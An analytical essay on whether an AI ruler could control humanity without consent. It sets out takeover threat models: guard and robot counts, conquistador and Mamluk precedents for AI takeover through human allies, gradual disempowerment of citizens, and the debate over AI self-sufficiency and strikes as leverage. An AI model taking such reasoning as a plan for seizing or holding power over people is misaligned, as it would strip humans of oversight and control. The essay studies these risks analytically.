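Governments have controlled people for decades without their acceptance, as the Soviet Union did in Eastern Europe. They tended to run short of guards, couldn't fully trust the people who worked for them, knew too little about what the population thought, and had to justify the expense at home. An AI ruler would have no voters to object to the expense, but policing would still use electricity and computers that it could have put toward something it wanted more. The Soviet leadership didn't have to win free elections for most of that time either, and the burden of the empire still helped persuade it to give up control.

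### Forty-one million guards

At the end of 1945 the Americans had about 5 soldiers in Japan for every 1,000 inhabitants, and nobody was fighting them. The world has about 8.2 billion people, so a single AI that governed all of them at the same ratio would need:

8.2 billion × 5 ÷ 1,000 = 41 million guards

The usual rule for an unsettled country is 20 security personnel per 1,000 inhabitants, which would mean 164 million for a world of 8.2 billion people. That ratio could be badly wrong, but even the ordinary American police ratio of the 1990s, 2.3 per 1,000, would require about 19 million.

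Nobody has anything like that number of suitable robots. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* (September 2026) reports that factories had 5 million industrial robots in use in 2025, or about one for every eight guards in the calculation. Most of these are mechanical arms fixed in one place, which would be useless on patrol. The federation's *Global Sales of Professional Service Robots Surge 24%* reports that businesses bought almost 250,000 service robots that year, nearly half of them for moving goods. It puts sales of full-size humanoid robots at only about 7,000.

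Humanoid production is growing, so it would be unrealistic to forecast from a rate of 7,000 a year, at which building 41 million would take almost 6,000 years. Reuters' *Humanoid robot sales tally hit 7,000 globally last year* (2026) quotes a Bank of America estimate of 90,000 shipments in 2026 and 1.2 million by 2030. If both are yearly figures, shipments would nearly double every year, and at that pace the running total would pass 41 million in 2035, assuming none of the robots broke down.

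This is a lot to expect of humanoid robots, which few customers use for work yet. Reuters reports that many of those sold in 2025 went to research institutions or to companies that wanted them to generate training data. Carmakers were trying out anywhere from a few to tens of them. Many also still need a remote human operator, so replacing a guard with a robot would still require a person to operate it.

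Guarding also includes a lot of desk work. East Germany had one secret police employee or informer for every sixty people. The same ratio worldwide would require about 137 million people, but software could do much of their work.

| Task | Could software do it? |
|---|---|
| Listening to calls, reading messages, matching records | Mostly |
| Keeping the pension, ration and permit records that people depend on | Mostly |
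| Picking up the gossip and grudges of a village | Partly, since people can talk where no device will hear them |
| Watching a bridge or a power line | Yes, but somebody has to turn up if there is trouble |
| Arresting a person or searching a house | No |
| Handing out food, mending a cable | No |

Cold Takes' *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* argues that AI systems no smarter than humans could still be dangerous because they could come to outnumber us. Their numbers would solve the shortage of listeners and clerks, but copying a program doesn't produce anyone who can make an arrest. In the earlier model of a demonstration, surveillance keeps the crowd small, while the number of people the police can arrest depends on how many officers there are. A ruler with excellent surveillance records but few guards could therefore still lose control of a street if enough people gathered there.

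The humanoid count leaves out military robots, and none of these figures include armed drones, which are far more numerous. Britain relied on aircraft in Iraq in the 1920s, when it put the air force in charge of the country and withdrew most of its soldiers, which saved a lot of money. But bombers could punish a village for not paying its taxes without being able to collect them, so the British still needed Iraqi police, locally recruited troops and officers on the ground who could tell the villages apart.

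### Would the guards obey?

Human guards can refuse orders, and fear of refusal has restrained many governments. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues point out that a government also can't do too much harm to the part of the population its soldiers and police come from, because they may overthrow it or stand aside while others do. Kulveit and colleagues expect AI to weaken both restraints by automating much of the work soldiers and police do.

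As long as it relied on human guards, an AI ruler would have to keep 41 million of them reasonably content, and probably their families too. At four people to a family, that is 164 million people, or 2 per cent of the world, so the ruler would still need acceptance from a small share of the population.

Machine guards might be more obedient than human ones. Kulveit and colleagues say that AI officials would not build up power bases of their own or defy authority out of conviction, "if successfully controlled". That condition matters because an AI ruler that employed thousands of other AI systems would have to make sure they wanted what it wanted, and its own human makers would already have failed at that task. Copies of itself might be safer, though they might not stay identical for long if they did different jobs and learned different things.

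Better surveillance would also improve a ruler's information, up to a point. In December 1989 Nicolae Ceaușescu, who ran one of the most heavily policed countries in Europe, called a mass rally in Bucharest to show that Romanians supported him. The crowd started booing, and he fled by helicopter the next day. An AI that read everyone's messages would probably have predicted this. But people write differently when they know their messages are being read, and even complete surveillance can't directly show what they would do if they stopped being afraid, which they may not know themselves.

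### Cortés, Pizarro and Afonso

An AI without bodies of its own could use human ones. The best-known historical argument for this is *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020), which covers three conquests of the early sixteenth century. Hernán Cortés and Francisco Pizarro overthrew the Aztec and Inca empires for Spain, and Afonso de Albuquerque seized ports around the Indian Ocean for Portugal.

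| | European soldiers | Local help | Other advantages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cortés, 1519–21 | About 500 at first, about 1,000 at the end | 80,000–200,000 warriors in the final assault | Horses, steel and guns; smallpox |
| Pizarro, from 1532 | 168 at first | Some of the Inca generals; puppet emperors | Horses, steel and guns; a plague and a civil war |
| Afonso, from 1506 | Usually about 1,000 | Allies from local conflicts | Somewhat better ships, armour and cannon |

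Kokotajlo argues that technology alone can't explain these conquests, because the Europeans' lead was modest, and slight against Afonso's enemies. He thinks they were also better at strategy and diplomacy, probably because they had more practice at this sort of conquest. So an AI might not need miraculous weapons or the ability to talk anyone into anything. He suggests picturing a war between humans and humans with AI advisers, in which the second side wins and the advisers somehow end up as the real rulers.

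Cortés had between 80 and 200 native warriors for every Spaniard in the final assault on the Aztec capital, so he needed acceptance from people who hated the Aztecs more than they feared him. This is close to Robinson's view that foreign rule depends on bargains with local leaders. The Spanish later broke their treaties with these allies, which is a good reason to be wary of helping an AI into power.

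The obvious objection is that disease helped the conquerors. Smallpox swept through Mexico in the middle of the war, and an epidemic had already hit the Incas. When readers raised this, Kokotajlo added a caveat that such conquests might need "times of chaos & disruption", but he withdrew it after reading three big histories of the subject. His best evidence is Afonso, who had neither a plague nor a civil war to help him. But Afonso took only ports, so he had few people to govern, which makes him a poor precedent for ruling a whole population.

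Kokotajlo's claim that the conquistadors had few failures also looks overstated. He says Afonso completed his plan by 1513, but that year Afonso attacked Aden, which controlled the way into the Red Sea, and failed to take it. Pánfilo de Narváez tried to conquer Florida in 1528. He led about 300 men inland, and four of them made it back to Spanish territory.

Another objection is that the Aztec and Inca empires were already divided, the first by its subjects' resentment and the second by civil war. This is true but not very comforting, since the modern world also has many resentful factions. More hopefully, those factions would probably have their own AI systems to advise them, whereas the Aztecs had no Spanish advisers to warn them about Cortés.

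The conquests are weaker evidence about how to keep power than about how to take it. Manco Inca, whom the Spanish had installed as a puppet, escaped and wiped out four columns of reinforcements sent against him. Spain took about forty years to secure Peru.

### The Mamluks

The Mamluks of medieval Egypt, who were slave soldiers, are a better comparison in one respect, because they overthrew the people who had trained them. Egypt's sultans bought boys, mostly Turkic ones from the steppe north of the Black Sea, converted them to Islam, trained them for years, then freed them and paid them with income from land. The sons of Mamluks were born free and could not normally become Mamluks, which was supposed to stop Mamluks from founding dynasties.

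In the 1240s Sultan al-Salih Ayyub built up a regiment of about a thousand mamluks, or slave soldiers. They helped to defeat a French crusade in 1250, just after he died. His heir, Turanshah, then tried to replace their commanders with his own men, and the mamluks murdered him. Mamluks ruled Egypt for the next 267 years.

Like the conquistadors, they took power at an unusually good moment, when a foreign army was in the country and the sultan was dead. This makes their case less useful for predicting what would happen with AI, although a government would also be most tempted to hand more of its work to AI during a crisis.

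The Mamluks are even weaker evidence that a ruler can do without acceptance. They shared their subjects' religion, and native scribes and judges did most of the daily governing. Above all, they beat the Mongols in 1260, two years after a Mongol army had sacked Baghdad. Egyptians had good reason to prefer Mamluk rule to Mongol conquest, and the shared external threat was about as clear as in West Berlin.

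The Mamluks' record also bears on whether armed servants stay loyal. Egypt had 47 Mamluk sultans, who ruled for less than six years on average, and many of them lost power to other Mamluks. Their training made the Mamluks superb soldiers but did not stop them from killing their employers. An AI ruler that relied on other AI systems, or on human officers, might have the same trouble.

### When a state stops needing its citizens

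The Mamluks lived off Egypt's peasants and could not do without them. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that states in general, even autocratic ones, have served their people partly because they needed them to work, pay taxes, fight and staff the offices. Being needed may give people more influence over a government than voting does, though voting is more visible. Governments extended schooling and political rights partly because they wanted skilled workers and willing soldiers. Kulveit is blunter in *Gradual Disempowerment, Shell Games and Flinches*, where he expects economies and states to stop looking after human interests once human thinking is no longer useful to them.

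People could lose their influence without any AI rebelling. Companies would replace workers because their competitors were doing so, and governments would automate their armies for the same reason. For over a century, about 60 per cent of American national output has gone to paying for labour. If that share fell towards zero, the government would collect its taxes from AI companies instead and would have less to lose by ignoring everyone else. People might still live comfortably or, at worst, AI systems might outbid them for land and energy until they couldn't afford to live.

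The main evidence comes from rentier states, which live on income such as oil revenue rather than their people's taxes. Their governments can pay off the army and the elite, and have less need to bargain with the public. *Position* (2026), a paper that proposes taxing AI use, makes the same comparison with Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman, and claims that most people in such countries live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries. Their citizens have had little political power but much oil money, which is closer to the comfortable version of disempowerment than to the deadly one. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil, and it remained one and saved much of the income. Oil money evidently does less damage where people already have firm control of their government.

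A reader commented that *Gradual Disempowerment* needs more concrete scenarios and more evidence of this kind. A grimmer example from history suggests that a brutal ruler's need for labour can keep people alive when nothing else will. By early 1942, Germany had captured more than three million Soviet soldiers and had let about two million of them die, mostly of hunger, disease and exposure. It began treating the survivors somewhat better when it ran short of workers. But the Nazis also murdered Jews whose labour they could have used.

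One reply to the theory is that democracies already look after people who don't work. Pensioners do well in most rich countries because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues answer that elections could survive but matter less if politicians relied on AI to draft and interpret laws. This is possible, but it needs more support than they give it, because voters can remove a government without understanding the laws it passed.

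Even if people noticed what was happening, the paper argues, they might not be able to stop it, because the pressures reinforce each other. A company that gains from replacing workers can spend the profits on lobbying and on changing public opinion, which makes the next replacement easier. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, highlights a related point about culture. Ideas that left people unable to support themselves have tended to die out with the people who held them, and that check would disappear once AI did the work.

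The usual remedy is to tax AI and share out the money. *Position* proposes that governments pass such a tax before they lose their reasons to care about citizens. Kulveit and colleagues doubt that redistribution solves the problem, because people who live on state payments have less leverage over the state. Both could be right, because a tax would keep people fed, but they would still need some way to punish a government that stopped paying.

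The theory concerns governments that slowly stop needing people, but it applies more strongly to an AI ruler. The Germans in France had to keep factory workers alive because they wanted what the factories made. A ruler that wanted nothing from people would lack even that reason for restraint, and might have no reason to govern them at all.

### AI still needs people

In 2026 no AI is close to that position. In January Ajeya Cotra, who works at the AI evaluation group METR, proposed a test of whether a population of AI systems is self-sufficient, which is whether it could keep itself running and go on making copies of itself if every human dropped dead. It would have to repair the power stations and the buildings that house its chips, mine quartz, turn it into silicon wafers and make new chips from them. She says that AI systems clearly can't do all this today.

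How long AI will depend on humans is very uncertain. In the debate *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Cotra says self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within ten years. Timothy Lee, a journalist who covers AI and robotics, gives it less than a 10 per cent chance within twenty years. His median estimate is fifty years, with a 10 or 20 per cent chance that it never happens.

Cotra and Lee disagree mostly about what is holding robots back. Cotra thinks the problem is more their software than their bodies, in which case better software could suddenly make existing machines much more useful. Lee thinks the bodies are a serious problem too. A human hand is full of touch sensors and heals when it gets cut, while a robot that has to go back to the factory every week is not worth owning. He also points to delivery robots that seemed to work well six years ago and still aren't everywhere.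 The sales figures support Lee's view for now, since even perfect software would have few humanoid bodies to control, but the market has barely started.

Lee also argues that chip production depends on knowledge nobody has written down. Thousands of people in Taiwan's chip plants know which machine needs which settings, and he thinks it could take the rest of humanity decades to restart the industry without them. Cotra replies that companies have a strong incentive to train AI on this knowledge, because chip production is already a bottleneck. A generally capable AI might also work out the missing knowledge from textbooks and by trial and error.

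This dependence lets people resist by refusing to work. Electricity workers could affect an AI ruler fastest, because its chips need constant power. Chip makers would affect it more slowly, since existing chips would keep working for years. Lee thinks that running a society without capable robots would take tens of millions of people, many of them at specific sites such as a mine in Chile. A ruler would struggle to guard them all.

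But people who could refuse to work for an AI might not do so. Lee imagines an AI that runs a whole society through humans with cameras and earpieces, and hopes they wouldn't put up with it. The history of coercive occupations is discouraging. Most French workers kept working for Germany, and the German government was paying the Ruhr miners who refused to work for France. Electricity workers who cut off an AI's power might also cut off the local hospital's. Cotra thinks AI systems could plausibly take over and keep firm control while still depending on humans for important physical work.

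An AI ruler would find refusal hardest to stop among people like the Taiwanese engineers, because it is hard to force people to share what they know. If it needed this kind of help, it would have a reason to want people's acceptance, or at least the engineers'.

An AI ruler would lose that reason once it no longer depended on people. Ajeya Cotra describes a later stage at which humans would be "worse than useless" at any physical goal and every country would rely on a fully automated military. A strike would then do the AI no harm. People may lose most of their leverage within about ten years if her forecast of self-sufficient AI is right, but would probably keep it for decades if Lee's is.
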